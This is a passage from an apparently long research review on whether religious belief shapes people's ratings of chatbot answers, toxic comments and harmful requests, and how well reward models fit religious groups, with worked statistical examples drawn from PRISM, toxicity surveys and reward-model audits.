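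The 9 points are an average over every kind of refusal. The statistical model did not include the topic or the rater, and its features together explained under 6% of the variation in scores. The software detected refusals by matching phrases, and at least one phrase about not holding personal opinions counted as both a refusal and a disclaimer. A polite statement of neutrality about God could therefore be counted as a refusal, just like a flat refusal to discuss a crime.

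A second figure in the paper may not be evidence for the penalty. In the 9% of conversations where at least one model refused, participants chose a model that had not refused 73% of the time. If one answer in four is a refusal, someone choosing at random will avoid it 75% of the time. The 73% is evidence of a dislike for refusals only if two or more models often refused in the same conversation, and Kirk and colleagues do not say how often that happened.

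There appears to be no published test of whether the refusal penalty differs by religion. It would require only a small addition to the regression:

score = a + b(refusal) + c(religious) + d(refusal × religious) + controls

The coefficient b is the penalty among non-religious raters, and d is the extra penalty among religious raters, or the leniency if d is positive. The controls would need to include topic, since models probably refuse more often on contested subjects, which believers may raise more often.

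Believers may like or dislike refusals. One who asks whether God exists may prefer a chatbot that declines to answer to one that answers "no". Another may think that "religion is a personal matter" treats religious belief as a matter of taste rather than truth. The two participants who asked about the best religion both scored a refusal above the middle of the scale, which at least suggests that people don't mark down every refusal equally.

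About 720 PRISM conversations contain a refusal. If these were spread evenly across participants, about 230 would come from Christians but only about 20 from Jews and 15 from Muslims, so the test would mostly compare Christians with people who have no religious affiliation.

### Which people choose the model

A religious difference in ratings would matter in practice if it changed which model people prefer. Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 models by how often each beat the others, and the ranking changed depending on which participants they included. Their written examples are about regions, not religions. Llama-2-7b, a small model from Meta, fell seven places when they counted only participants from Asia, and Mistral-7b rose seven places when they counted only those from Africa.

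The ranking also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. If believers had more conversations about controversial subjects, they could appear to favour Zephyr even if their tastes were the same as everyone else's. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by using 1,246 participants who had completed equal numbers of each type of conversation. Kirk and colleagues also drew random samples of 100 people and found that almost any of the ten best models could rank first, so a ranking by PRISM's few dozen Muslims or Jews would mostly reflect chance.

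The researchers then simulated one group choosing a model for everybody. In each run, they took a sample of participants, picked the model that sample had rated highest on average, and used other people's ratings to calculate how satisfied those people would be with it. Some samples came from the whole American or British group, while others came only from men, only from white participants or only from people aged 45 and over.

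When only one group chose the model, people outside that group tended to be worse off. In the American data, a model picked by 100 men served the population worse than one picked by 100 people drawn from everyone. A model picked by 100 white participants raised the population's average satisfaction but left non-white participants worse off.

Kirk and colleagues did not run the experiment by religion. To do so, they could let 100 non-religious people choose a chatbot and then measure how satisfied religious participants were with it. The result would matter to anyone training a model on PRISM's pooled scores, because most participants are non-religious. The findings for gender and ethnicity show that one group's choice can leave another less satisfied. They can't be carried over to religion, because believers and non-believers may disagree about chatbots when men and women do not, or the reverse.

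### Answers that participants never saw

A problem with the chatbots' answers may be harder to fix than the lack of analysis. People can show a preference for a religious answer only if a chatbot offers them one, and *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) presents evidence that chatbots seldom do.

A team based mostly at Meta surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. The researchers prepared three of the answers to differ in values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. Some sets contrasted secular-rational values, which stress reason and social change, with traditional values, which stress religion and inherited belief. In every country, people's choices varied widely along this dimension.

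The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, classify the answers. In English, all 21 models leaned towards the secular-rational side. When a model produced four answers to a request, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, averaged over the models. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. One person would like a reply that draws on their faith, and another would like to hear that healing takes time. If every candidate answer is about time and healing, the first person will pick whichever is best written, and the data will record no religious preference.

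They tested for the problem in PRISM, which they call the most diverse open preference dataset. Several standard methods had little success using PRISM's original answers to train models towards traditional values or the other values in the study. The same methods worked much better on sets of four answers written by one model that had been told to represent diverse values. That instruction raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

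If a comparison of believers' and non-believers' scores in PRISM found no difference, the two groups might agree about chatbots, or they might have been choosing among four versions of the same secular answer. PRISM would provide better evidence on answers that deny or dismiss religion, if there are enough of them, because believers could at least mark those down.

The traditional side of the scale covers more than religion, so someone who chooses a traditional answer isn't necessarily a believer. Zhang and colleagues matched their survey samples to national populations on age, gender, education and region, but not on religion. The variety in people's choices shows that some people want traditional answers, but not that those people are believers.

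### Later datasets and a survey of expectations

Other researchers have since reused PRISM, though apparently not to compare scores by religion. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) used a method of the same name, which turns people's choices into written principles, to look for principles that would explain the unusual tastes of two groups of PRISM participants. The groups were defined by region of birth, and one liked Mistral-7b while the other disliked Llama-2-7b. The samples were small, with 30 and 80 pairs of answers. The same procedure could produce principles for believers and non-believers.

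*Drift* (2025), a study of how to adapt chatbots to individuals, reproduces a PRISM profile in which the participant typed "christianity" as her religion. The study used PRISM only for qualitative checks, partly because each person supplied at most 50 usable examples. It also cautions that there is no guarantee people's ratings are guided by the identity they state in a profile, a doubt that applies to any analysis by religion. Someone who lists Christianity, for example, may judge a chatbot's answer as a teacher, or as a person in a hurry. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, brought back 530 of the original participants and includes their religion in its description of the sample.

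Newer preference datasets fix one of PRISM's weaknesses by having many people judge the same answers. Zhang and colleagues released 233,319 comparisons, in which at least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) published rankings of answers to contested questions, together with the values behind people's preferences. One question is whether people should stop eating beef, on which a Hindu rater might well have a religious view. CoVal's profiles of its 1,012 raters cover age, gender, education, country and attitudes to AI, but not religion, so an analyst could compare raters in India with those elsewhere but could not tell which raters were Hindu.

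The closest thing to a direct comparison of religious and less religious people is a survey that included no chatbot answers. In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) showed 1,125 Americans ten questions each from a pool of 343. Most were personal or moral and did not mention religion, such as how to practise forgiveness or save a marriage after infidelity. Participants rated from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes") whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

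More religious participants generally expected more references to religion. Wingate and colleagues call the relationship strong but show it only in a chart. Non-religious participants also gave moderate ratings, so the two groups seem to differ in degree. Across all participants, the typical rating was about 3, or "Maybe".

The finding only indirectly supports the idea that believers want something different from chatbots. The instructions asked participants to imagine a conversation between two ordinary people, not one with a machine. They also introduced the questions as "ethical, moral or religious", which may have put religion into participants' minds. Participants' expectations may also differ from their preferences. An atheist may expect advice on grief to mention prayer but dislike it when it does, and a believer may go to a chatbot for advice that a priest would not give.

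Wingate and colleagues also put 150 of the questions to 27 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On average, about 8% of the answers mentioned religion. This overstates how rarely models mention religion in general, because the researchers had kept the questions where the models' behaviour differed most from people's expectations. Still, it suggests that the shortage of religious answers continued after the models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Anyone who collected new ratings by religion using the models' default answers would risk repeating PRISM's problem.

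### Models of late 2023

In October 2023, Kirk and colleagues selected the models for PRISM, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, and they collected the ratings from 22 November to 22 December. Developers have since released several generations of successors, so the results that depend most on the models are the most out of date. The size of the refusal penalty reflects how those models phrased their refusals. A one-word "yes" to the question of God's existence came from a type of model that few people would now use as a chatbot.

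The timing of data collection also affected the topics. Collection began less than seven weeks after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and about 4% of the opening messages are about the Israel–Palestine conflict. On that subject in particular, ratings by Jewish and Muslim participants may reflect the war as much as any lasting difference between the groups.

Evidence about the participants should stay relevant longer. If believers in 2023 disliked answers that treated faith as a private hobby, they probably still do, whichever model writes the answers. Researchers could examine whether they did using PRISM's existing data.

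## Toxicity and harm ratings by people to whom religion matters

The clearest evidence that religious people rate text differently comes from ratings of social media comments, not chatbot answers. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveyed 17,280 people in the United States. Raters were more likely to call a comment toxic the more important religion was in their lives. Other researchers have since reanalysed the data and looked for similar differences in ratings of hate speech and of requests to AI systems, with less clear results.

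### The 2021 toxicity survey

Kumar and colleagues collected 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, an anonymous message board, and recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Raters saw 20 comments per session. Five people rated each comment on a five-point scale from "Not at all toxic" (0) to "Extremely toxic" (4). Anyone who found a comment at least slightly toxic also ticked the reasons, such as insult, threat or profanity.

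The comments are not typical of what people read online. The researchers ran a pilot survey to find where people disagreed most along the range of scores from Perspective, an automated toxicity detector from Google's Jigsaw unit. They then drew more comments from those parts of the range and left out most of the harmless ones. The gap between religious and non-religious raters might be smaller on a random sample, where nearly everyone would answer "Not at all toxic" most of the time.

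Raters answered the question about religion after they had finished rating, so the question can't have prompted anyone to rate as a believer. Religion was very important to 31% of them, somewhat important to 23%, not too important to 12% and not important to 32%.

To analyse the ratings, the researchers counted "Moderately toxic" or higher as a yes and anything lower as a no. They then fitted a logistic regression:

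ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b(religious importance) + controls

p is the probability that a rater marks a comment as toxic. The controls were raters' age, gender, race, LGBTQ+ identity, politics, education and parenthood, their opinions about technology and toxic content, and whether they had seen or been the target of toxic content. The coefficient b therefore compares people who gave the same answers to these questions but differed in how much religion mattered to them. Every rater lived in the United States, so differences between countries can't explain the result.

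### From odds ratios to percentages

Kumar and colleagues report b as an odds ratio, exp(b). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. For raters to whom religion was very important, the odds ratio was 1.840 compared with raters to whom it was not important. That ratio would raise odds of 0.25 to 0.46, which is a probability of 0.46/1.46, or 31.5%.

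If a non-religious rater has a 20% chance of marking a comment as toxic, an otherwise similar rater who is very religious has a 31.5% chance. That is 57% more likely, although the odds are 84% higher. For the same odds ratio, the gap in percentage points depends on the starting probability. The starting probabilities in the table below are illustrative, and the intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

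| Importance of religion | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not important | 1 (comparison group) | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Not too important | 1.216 (1.16 to 1.28) | 6.0% | 23.3% | 54.9% |
| Somewhat important | 1.572 (1.51 to 1.64) | 7.6% | 28.2% | 61.1% |
| Very important | 1.840 (1.77 to 1.91) | 8.8% | 31.5% | 64.8% |

The paper's appendix calls the model a logistic regression and its results odds ratios, but one line of the paper describes the link function as logarithmic. If that line were right, 1.840 would be a ratio of probabilities, and a probability of 20% would become 36.8%.

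The odds rise at every step, and the three intervals don't overlap. Even raters who called religion "not too important" marked more comments as toxic than those who called it "not important". No characteristic in the model had a larger coefficient than calling religion "very important". The odds ratio was 1.644 for LGBTQ+ raters, 1.483 for people who had been the target of toxic comments and 1.330 for parents.

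The gap is also too large to come only from comments about religion, unless these were very common in the sample. Suppose that non-religious raters mark 20% of comments as toxic and very religious raters mark 31.5%. Comments about religion could explain the whole difference only if they made up at least 11.5% of the sample, and at that minimum, every very religious rater would have to call all of them toxic and every non-religious rater none. Religious raters were therefore probably stricter about ordinary insults and swearing too, and not only about subjects such as God, sex and blasphemy.

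Religious raters were also more likely to tick specific reasons for calling a comment toxic. The odds of labelling a toxic comment a threat were 1.878 times as high for raters to whom religion was very important as for non-religious raters. The corresponding figures were about 1.6 for profanity, 1.452 for insults and 1.305 for attacks on somebody's identity. A dislike of bad language might explain the increase for profanity, but not why the increase was largest for threats. Raters could tick several reasons, so some of these increases may only mean that religious raters ticked more boxes.

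### Monotonic Precision Area

The regression shows that religious raters gave higher scores, but not whether they gave them to the comments that other people also found most toxic. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) examined this at Google in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. They grouped Kumar and colleagues' raters by religious importance, age and sexuality together, so one group might be young heterosexual raters to whom religion was important. They then measured whether the rest of the crowd was more likely to find a comment harmful when a group gave it a higher score.

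Their measure, Monotonic Precision Area (MPA), takes five steps:

1. Choose a cut-off on the 0 to 4 scale. Count each rating from outside the group as "harmful" if it reaches the cut-off.
2. Take all the comments to which the group gave a particular score, s. Precision(s) is the share of outside ratings on those comments that count as harmful.
3. Compare the precision at each score with the highest precision found so far among the lower scores, and add up the differences: Y(s) = Σ [Precision(s) − max Precision(j)]. The sum runs over i from 0 to s − 1, and the maximum covers every score j up to i.
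4. Add the values of Y(s) for all the scores and divide by the largest total possible, which is 6 on a five-point scale. If the result is negative, record it as 0.
5. Repeat for cut-offs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and average the results.

For a simpler example, suppose that a group scores comments on a three-point scale, and that other people consider harmful 10% of the comments the group scored 0, 40% of those it scored 1 and 80% of those it scored 2. Then Y(1) is 0.4 − 0.1, or 0.3, and Y(2) is (0.8 − 0.1) + (0.8 − 0.4), or 1.1. The total is 1.4, and dividing it by 2, the largest possible total on this scale, gives an MPA of 0.70.

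If other people find 30% of the comments that the group scored 2 to be harmful, Y(2) falls to (0.3 − 0.1) + (0.3 − 0.4), or 0.1, and the MPA is only 0.20. The second bracket is negative because the group's highest score is a weaker sign of harm than its middle score.

Mishra and colleagues found that the groups to whom religion was important consistently had lower MPA. They checked this with a permutation test, which shuffles the raters' group labels many times and counts how often a difference at least as large appears by chance. This happened in less than 5% of the shuffles (p < 0.05), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, though it could still be small.

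### Inconsistent scoring or a different standard

A low MPA has at least two possible explanations. Religious raters may use the scale less consistently, which would make their scores less informative than other raters' scores. Or they may use it just as consistently but apply a different standard from the reference crowd.

An invented example shows why MPA can't tell these explanations apart. Take 300 comments in three sets of 100, which other people find harmful 10%, 40% and 80% of the time. Four groups score them from 0 to 2:

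| How the group scores | Precision at 0 | Precision at 1 | Precision at 2 | MPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the three sets 0, 1 and 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Does the same, but scores 30% of each set at random | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Is stricter: gives 2 to both of the more harmful sets, and splits the mildest set between 0 and 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Objects to swearing: gives 2 to 40 of the mildest comments because they contain it | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

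The careless group, the strict group and the group that objects to swearing all have an MPA of about 0.50. Only the careless group is unreliable, so a developer who dropped all three would also lose the consistent views of the other two.

The strict group is the most relevant case here, because Kumar and colleagues had already found that religious raters gave higher scores. A group that ranks the comments almost the same way as everyone else, but gives the top score more readily, can have a lower MPA for that reason alone. The two findings about religion may therefore partly describe the same behaviour. Higher scores don't always go with a poor result, though. Raters aged 18 to 24 also marked more comments as toxic than those aged 35 to 44, yet they did best on Mishra and colleagues' combined measure.

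That combined measure averages MPA with Weighted Recall Area, which is the chance that a group gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A group with a low MPA but a high Weighted Recall Area broadly agrees with the crowd about which comments are harmful but differs about how harmful they are. The difference that Mishra and colleagues report for religious raters is in MPA, and it also lowered those raters' combined score.

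Comparing a group's ratings with a second reference can help show whether the group was careless or applied a different standard. Mishra and colleagues did this with another dataset, in which people from several ethnic groups rated AI-generated images and trained raters judged the same images by written guidelines. Groups of Black raters had the lowest MPA when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the trained raters. Careless raters should have done badly in both comparisons. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the guidelines covered harms to marginalised groups that the crowd tended to miss.

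The toxicity dataset has no ratings by trained raters, so Mishra and colleagues could compare its religious raters only with the crowd. Religious raters were a majority of that crowd, since 54% of the people surveyed called religion somewhat or very important. When the researchers assessed one religious group, the reference still included the ratings of other religious groups. If religious raters have a standard of their own, it probably varies among them, perhaps by denomination, which the survey did not record.

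Researchers could test the two explanations with the existing data. The same five people usually rated all 20 comments in a set, so most sets should include at least two raters to whom religion was somewhat or very important. If these raters agree with each other about comments that non-religious raters find harmless, they share a standard. If they disagree with each other as much as with everyone else, inconsistent scoring is more likely. Neither paper reports this comparison.

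Like religious raters, LGBTQ+ raters marked more comments as toxic and had lower MPA. Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ raters may recognise hostile language that other people overlook, because they are so often its target. Anyone who accepts this explanation needs a reason to rule out a similar one for religious raters. Mishra and colleagues say that their metrics can't explain why groups differ and shouldn't be used to exclude a group.

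### Attacks on a rater's own religion

Muslims might judge an insult to Muslims more harshly than other people do. The best data for testing this is the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which records its raters' religion and the groups that each post attacks. In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2024) analysed 135,556 labels that 8,472 people gave to posts from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube. Raters answered yes, no or maybe when asked whether each post contained hate speech.

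The raters included 3,350 Christians, 1,608 atheists and 2,191 people who chose "nothing". Unlike PRISM, the corpus separates convinced atheists from people who just have no religion. Other groups were small: 128 Jews, 126 Buddhists, 60 Mormons, 56 Muslims and 37 Hindus.

Giorgi and colleagues paired each label from a group with the labels that people outside the group gave to the same post. They summarised the pairs with two numbers:

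Intensity = (pairs where the group saw more hate − pairs where it saw less) / all pairs that differ

Prevalence = pairs that differ / all pairs

If 70 of 100 pairs matched, the Christian saw more hate than the non-Christian in 20, and the Christian saw less in 10, the intensity would be 10/30, or 0.33, and the prevalence would be 0.30. Giorgi and colleagues call these differences "overestimates" and "underestimates", but nobody knows the correct labels, so an overestimate only means that a group saw more hate than the others did.

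Religious raters generally saw more hate than other raters, and atheists were among the groups that saw the least. This agrees with Kumar and colleagues' finding, although the comparison doesn't adjust for age, politics or education. The difference again extends beyond religious subjects. One of the larger gaps was in posts about people with impaired hearing or sight, where atheists saw less hate than other raters.

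The evidence on attacks against a rater's own group is weaker. Giorgi and colleagues compared how members of a targeted group and outsiders labelled posts attacking that group, across 29 characteristics including religions. They found significant differences for 16. Members of the targeted group saw more hate than outsiders did in ten cases and less in six. Most of the differences were mild.

Giorgi and colleagues conclude that people have a mild tendency to be more sensitive to hate against their own group. Ten of the 16 differences point that way, which is thin support, since ten or more would do so about 23% of the time if each were equally likely to go either way. Mormons are the only religious group they single out in discussing this test. Mormons' labels differed considerably from other people's on posts attacking Mormons, but that finding depends on the labels of at most 60 people.

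The shortage of raters is a particular problem for Muslims, who account for 38% of the religious targets in the corpus but only 0.7% of its raters. At the average of about 17 labels each, the 56 Muslim raters supplied around 950 labels, only some of which were for posts about Islam. Non-Muslims therefore made nearly all the judgements about whether a post was hateful to Muslims.

A few posts may also have a large influence on the comparisons. A post with 200 ratings, 84 of them from Christians, yields 9,744 pairs of a Christian and a non-Christian, while a post with four ratings, two of them from Christians, yields only four. *Rating the Raters* (2026) describes a version of the corpus in which 70 comments have more than 200 ratings each. If the raters of those comments have the same religious make-up as the rest, each comment has ratings from roughly 80 Christians and 40 atheists, enough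 to compare the two groups on the same text.

### Requests to an AI assistant

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is a newer dataset that comes closer to the safety ratings AI developers use. In it, 100 Americans rated 150 requests that somebody might send to an AI assistant. They scored the harm from 0 to 100, assuming that the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer. Asking about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and asking how to traffic children across borders marked the top. Most requests were borderline, such as a question about which objects appear most often in the academic literature on self-harm.

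All 100 people rated all 150 requests, so differences between raters cannot be due to their having seen different material. Li and colleagues tested ten demographic characteristics, including how important religion was to the rater, and three psychological factors. They used lasso, a method that keeps only the predictors that improve a model enough to justify including them. Education, gender, politics and experience of online toxicity helped to predict the ratings, but the importance of religion did not.

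This result doesn't overturn the one from 2021. The dataset contains 15,000 ratings, but a comparison by religion depends on the number of raters, and with only 100 people it could easily miss a moderate difference in the population. The task was also different. If religious raters in the 2021 survey were reacting mainly to hostile or coarse language, they would have had little to react to in a polite request for dangerous information.

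Li and colleagues then tested whether raters' characteristics mattered more for some kinds of request. Raters to whom religion was important gave slightly more weight to sexual content (coefficient 0.020, p = 0.009) and to social harm (0.018, p = 0.019). The result for sexual content fits the idea that belief affects ratings mainly on certain subjects.

Both effects are tiny, however. The researchers standardised every variable, so a coefficient of 0.020 means that a rater one standard deviation above average in religious importance would score a request one standard deviation above average in sexual content 0.020 standard deviations higher than the model otherwise predicts. If scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, for example, the difference would be 0.6 points. The characteristics and request features could also be combined in more than 800 ways, so a few p-values between 0.009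 and 0.019 would be unsurprising even if religion had no effect.

### Traditional values

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) examined how raters' beliefs relate to their toxicity ratings and included a scale of traditionalism. Such a scale measures attachment to traditional values, not religious faith, so a link between traditionalism and toxicity ratings is at best indirect evidence about believers.

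The distinction affects how to read PluriHarms. One of Li and colleagues' three psychological factors contrasts tradition, authority and purity with pleasure and excitement. Another contrasts power and authority with concern for the welfare of all people. The lasso included these factors alongside religious importance, so it was likely to drop religious importance if the values that often accompany it predicted the ratings better. The factor for power and authority had a coefficient of 0.036 for sexual content, nearly twice that of religious importance.

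Whether a statistical model should adjust for values such as traditionalism depends on the question. If a religious upbringing makes people more traditional, and their traditionalism makes them stricter raters, adjusting for it removes part of religion's effect. Developers need the unadjusted difference if they want to know whether religious users would judge an answer differently. Testing whether faith itself changes ratings requires comparing believers and non-believers who are equally traditional, and 100 raters are too few to do that well.

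## Whether reward models and rating predictors fit religious groups equally well

Differences between religious and non-religious raters affect chatbot users through the models that developers train on ratings. Researchers can test how well such models fit a group in two ways. They can count how often a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, ranks answers in the same order as the group's members did. Or they can train a program to predict individual raters' scores and check whether adding the raters' religion to its input improves the predictions. Tests of reward models have found large gaps between religious groups, but the gaps depend on very few people. There appears to be no published test of how much religion alone improves predictions.

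### Agreement with PRISM's participants

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine public reward models on PRISM's conversations. They grouped participants by religion, age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, ethnicity and location. For religion, they used PRISM's detailed categories except "Other" and "Prefer not to say", which left ten groups.

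Each reward model scored the same answers that the participants had scored. For every pair of answers to the same message, the researchers checked whether the model and the participant put the same answer first:

Agreement(g) = pairs that the model and members of group g ranked alike / all pairs from group g

Gap = highest Agreement(g) − lowest Agreement(g)

A participant who scored four answers supplied six pairs, and a model that ranked answers at random would agree with about half of them. The measure does not account for how generously people score. In the audit, Christians gave an average score of 67.2 and non-religious participants gave 64.3, but a model could agree equally often with both groups if they ranked the answers in the same order. The formula treats equal scores as a preference for the second answer in the pair, which tends to pull agreement towards 50% for groups that often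 give equal scores.

| Reward model | Religion gap (percentage points) | p-value for religion | Location gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 16.1 | < 0.001 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 14.9 | < 0.001 | 8.1 | 1.9 |
| Tulu-v2.5-13B | 14.7 | < 0.001 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 12.7 | < 0.001 | 6.2 | 1.1 |
| RISE-Judge-Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 | 0.22 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 10.0 | < 0.001 | 7.3 | 0.8 |
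| Eurus-RM-7B | 9.9 | < 0.001 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 8.4 | < 0.001 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| GRM-Gemma2-2B | 7.8 | < 0.001 | 5.8 | 4.6 |

The religion gap averages 11.6 points, about twice the average for location. It is the largest gap for any attribute in seven of the nine models. Li and colleagues list religion, location and ethnicity among the most critical factors.

However, the size of the gap is a poor guide to how unequally the models treat religions, because it depends on the two most extreme groups, and very small groups are the most likely to be extreme by chance. Four of the ten groups had no more than ten members, and the three Sikhs supplied only about 140 pairs. Even if every pair were independent, the margin of error on the Sikhs' agreement would be about 8 points, and a model that fitted all ten groups equally well would show a gap of about 7 points on average.

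RISE-Judge and FsfairX had nearly identical gaps, but only the FsfairX result was statistically significant. The significance test covers all ten groups together, so a modest difference between the 711 non-religious participants and the 458 Christians could make a result significant while a few Sikhs or Hindus determined the size of the gap. The p-values are probably also too small, because individual participants contributed many pairs. The results for the nine models are not independent of each other, because the researchers tested them all on the same participants.

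A comparison between Christians and non-religious participants would be much more reliable. Li and colleagues plot each group's deviation from the average agreement, but they don't give the rates in their tables or say in their discussion which religious groups the models fitted best or worst.

### How equal agreement can hide a failure

Even a precise overall rate could miss the kind of disagreement that matters most here. Suppose that Christians and non-believers each supply 1,000 pairs, of which 50 come from questions about religion. That is close to religion's share of PRISM's opening messages. A reward model might then agree with the two groups as follows:

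| Questions | Agreement with Christians | Agreement with non-believers |
|---|---|---|
| About religion (50 pairs) | 15 (30%) | 40 (80%) |
| Everything else (950 pairs) | 635 (66.8%) | 610 (64.2%) |
| All (1,000 pairs) | 650 (65%) | 650 (65%) |

The overall gap is zero, so the model would pass the audit. On questions about religion, though, it disagrees with the Christians' choices more than twice as often as it agrees with them. A developer who trained a chatbot with this reward model would push the chatbot towards religious answers that most of these Christians had rejected. The overall gap doesn't show this because agreement that is 2.6 points better on all other questions is enough to cancel the 50-point gap on religion.

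A reward model can agree less often with one religious group's choices in PRISM even if it fits all groups equally well on any given question, because participants wrote their own messages. If Muslims happened to ask more questions that drew four almost equally good answers, their choices would be harder to predict, and the model would agree with them less often than with Christians.

Researchers could address both problems by reporting agreement for each combination of religion and topic. If Christians opened a third of PRISM's 441 conversations about religion, they supplied up to about 880 pairs in the opening turns. That would be enough to detect a gap like the one in the example, but there would be too few pairs from Sikhs and Buddhists to compare those two groups.

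### Opinion surveys and a different measure of fit

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) measured fit by comparing the scores of seven open reward models with the opinions of different groups. It used 493 questions from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. The survey data include respondents' religion and how often they attend services.

For each question, Elle had the reward model score every possible answer and converted the scores into percentages:

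P(answer) = exp(score of the answer) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

Elle then compared these percentages with the share of each group that chose each answer:

Alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / largest possible distance]

For ordered answers, such as those running from "very good" to "very bad", the distance measures what share of the answers would have to move along the scale, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. An alignment of 1 means the two distributions are identical.

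Alignment and agreement can give different results. Suppose 90% of regular churchgoers and 60% of other people answer yes to a yes-or-no question, while the reward model's scores translate into 55% for yes. The model's alignment is 0.65 with the churchgoers and 0.95 with the others, although it ranks "yes" first, as the majority of both groups would. A group can thus have low alignment because its members are unusually united, even when the model ranks their preferred answer first.

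Elle found that the models fitted people from the American South and people with less formal education best. They fitted "certain religious groups" worse than, for example, people on low incomes, but only a chart identifies those groups. The models' rankings of religious groups by fit were somewhat similar, with an average correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order in every model. The average correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.44 for groups defined by attendance at services.

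For PRISM, Elle used the merged religious groups and a distance measure suited to unordered answers. Alignment with all participants together ranged from 0.73 for the Beaver reward model to 0.93 for one from the OpenAssistant project, and alignment depended more on the model than on the demographic group. Part of that range may come from the scale of the scores, because tripling all of a model's scores would change its percentages, and so its alignment, without changing any rankings. Elle charts the PRISM results for religious groups but draws no conclusion about a particular religion.

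Both Elle and Li and colleagues grouped people by religion alone, so their results for religion are separate from those for other attributes, but neither study adjusted for those attributes. If a model fits people in the South well, for example, it will tend to fit whichever religions are common there.

### Bias about a religion and fit to its members

A reward model is biased about a religion if, for instance, it scores a sentence that links Muslims with terrorism higher than one that doesn't. It fits Muslims poorly if its rankings differ from the choices Muslims make. Either problem can occur without the other. A model might never favour an insult to Muslims but still rank a secular answer about grief above the one most Muslims would choose. Another might match Muslims' choices on nearly every subject but favour a hostile stereotype in the few questions that mention Muslims.

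Elle tested for stereotypes separately, using two existing sets of test questions. In one question from the BBQ set, witnesses see a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing, and the question asks who probably planted the bomb. The possible answers are the Muslim, the Christian, and that nobody can tell. The last answer is correct unless the question adds that the Christian confessed, as one version does.

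The seven models behaved very differently. Beaver never gave its highest score to the "unknown" answer, while the smallest OpenAssistant model in the Pythia family strongly favoured it. Elle therefore looked at Beaver's choices between the other two answers, where guessing would be right half the time. Beaver chose correctly in 60% of questions about Muslims, 39% about Christians and 36% about Jews.

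No Muslim or Jewish raters took part in the test, so these figures don't mean that Beaver serves Muslims better than Jews. They don't directly measure prejudice either, because the stereotyped answer was correct in half of the questions. The other collection, StereoSet, is even less informative about religion because its religious material covers only three terms, "Muslim", "Bible" and "Brahmin".

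Li and colleagues asked language models such as GPT-4o to imagine being a member of each group and answer contested questions, such as whether to ban abortion, in 50 words or fewer. A reward model then scored the answers. Those written from a non-religious perspective received the highest average score, −6.33, compared with −6.94 for Christian answers, −7.08 for Muslim ones and −7.23 for Buddhist ones. These scores do not measure how well the reward model fits each group.

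Only the differences between these scores are meaningful. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.61 means the non-religious answer is preferred to the Christian one with odds of about 1.8 to 1. This is evidence that the reward model favours answers in a secular voice. It doesn't show that the model fits Christians badly, because many Christians might reject GPT-4o's idea of a Christian answer. Similarly, a real Buddhist asked whether to legalise internet gambling might well answer without mentioning Buddhism.

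The same distinction affects attempts to correct the problem. Li and colleagues retrained two reward models to give equal scores to answers written for different groups, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without that penalty, a model could meet the equality requirement by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless. For the model based on Llama, the average agreement gap across all nine attributes fell from 5.5 to 3.1 points, but its score on a set of difficult chat questions also fell, from 84.9 to 73.9. Li and colleagues do not report a separate result for religion. Equal scores may also be the wrong goal for some questions. If Christians clearly prefer one answer about abortion and non-believers prefer the other, a model that scores both answers equally fits neither group.

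### Predicting scores from a rater's religion

Elle tested whether reward models match a group's opinions better when their input includes a short instruction about a trait, such as one to answer as if one's religion were Hinduism. Across 12 traits, including religion and attendance at services, the instructions changed the results only slightly, and most models did better without them. These effects combine all the traits, so they don't show whether religion was more or less useful than age or income.

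Unlike those reward models, the predictor that Zhang and Çöltekin trained on the 2021 toxicity data learned to use such information. It received a comment's text and a rater's attributes, including how important religion was to the rater, and predicted whether that rater would call the comment toxic. They also trained it to place raters who gave the same label close together in an abstract space, and raters who disagreed further apart.

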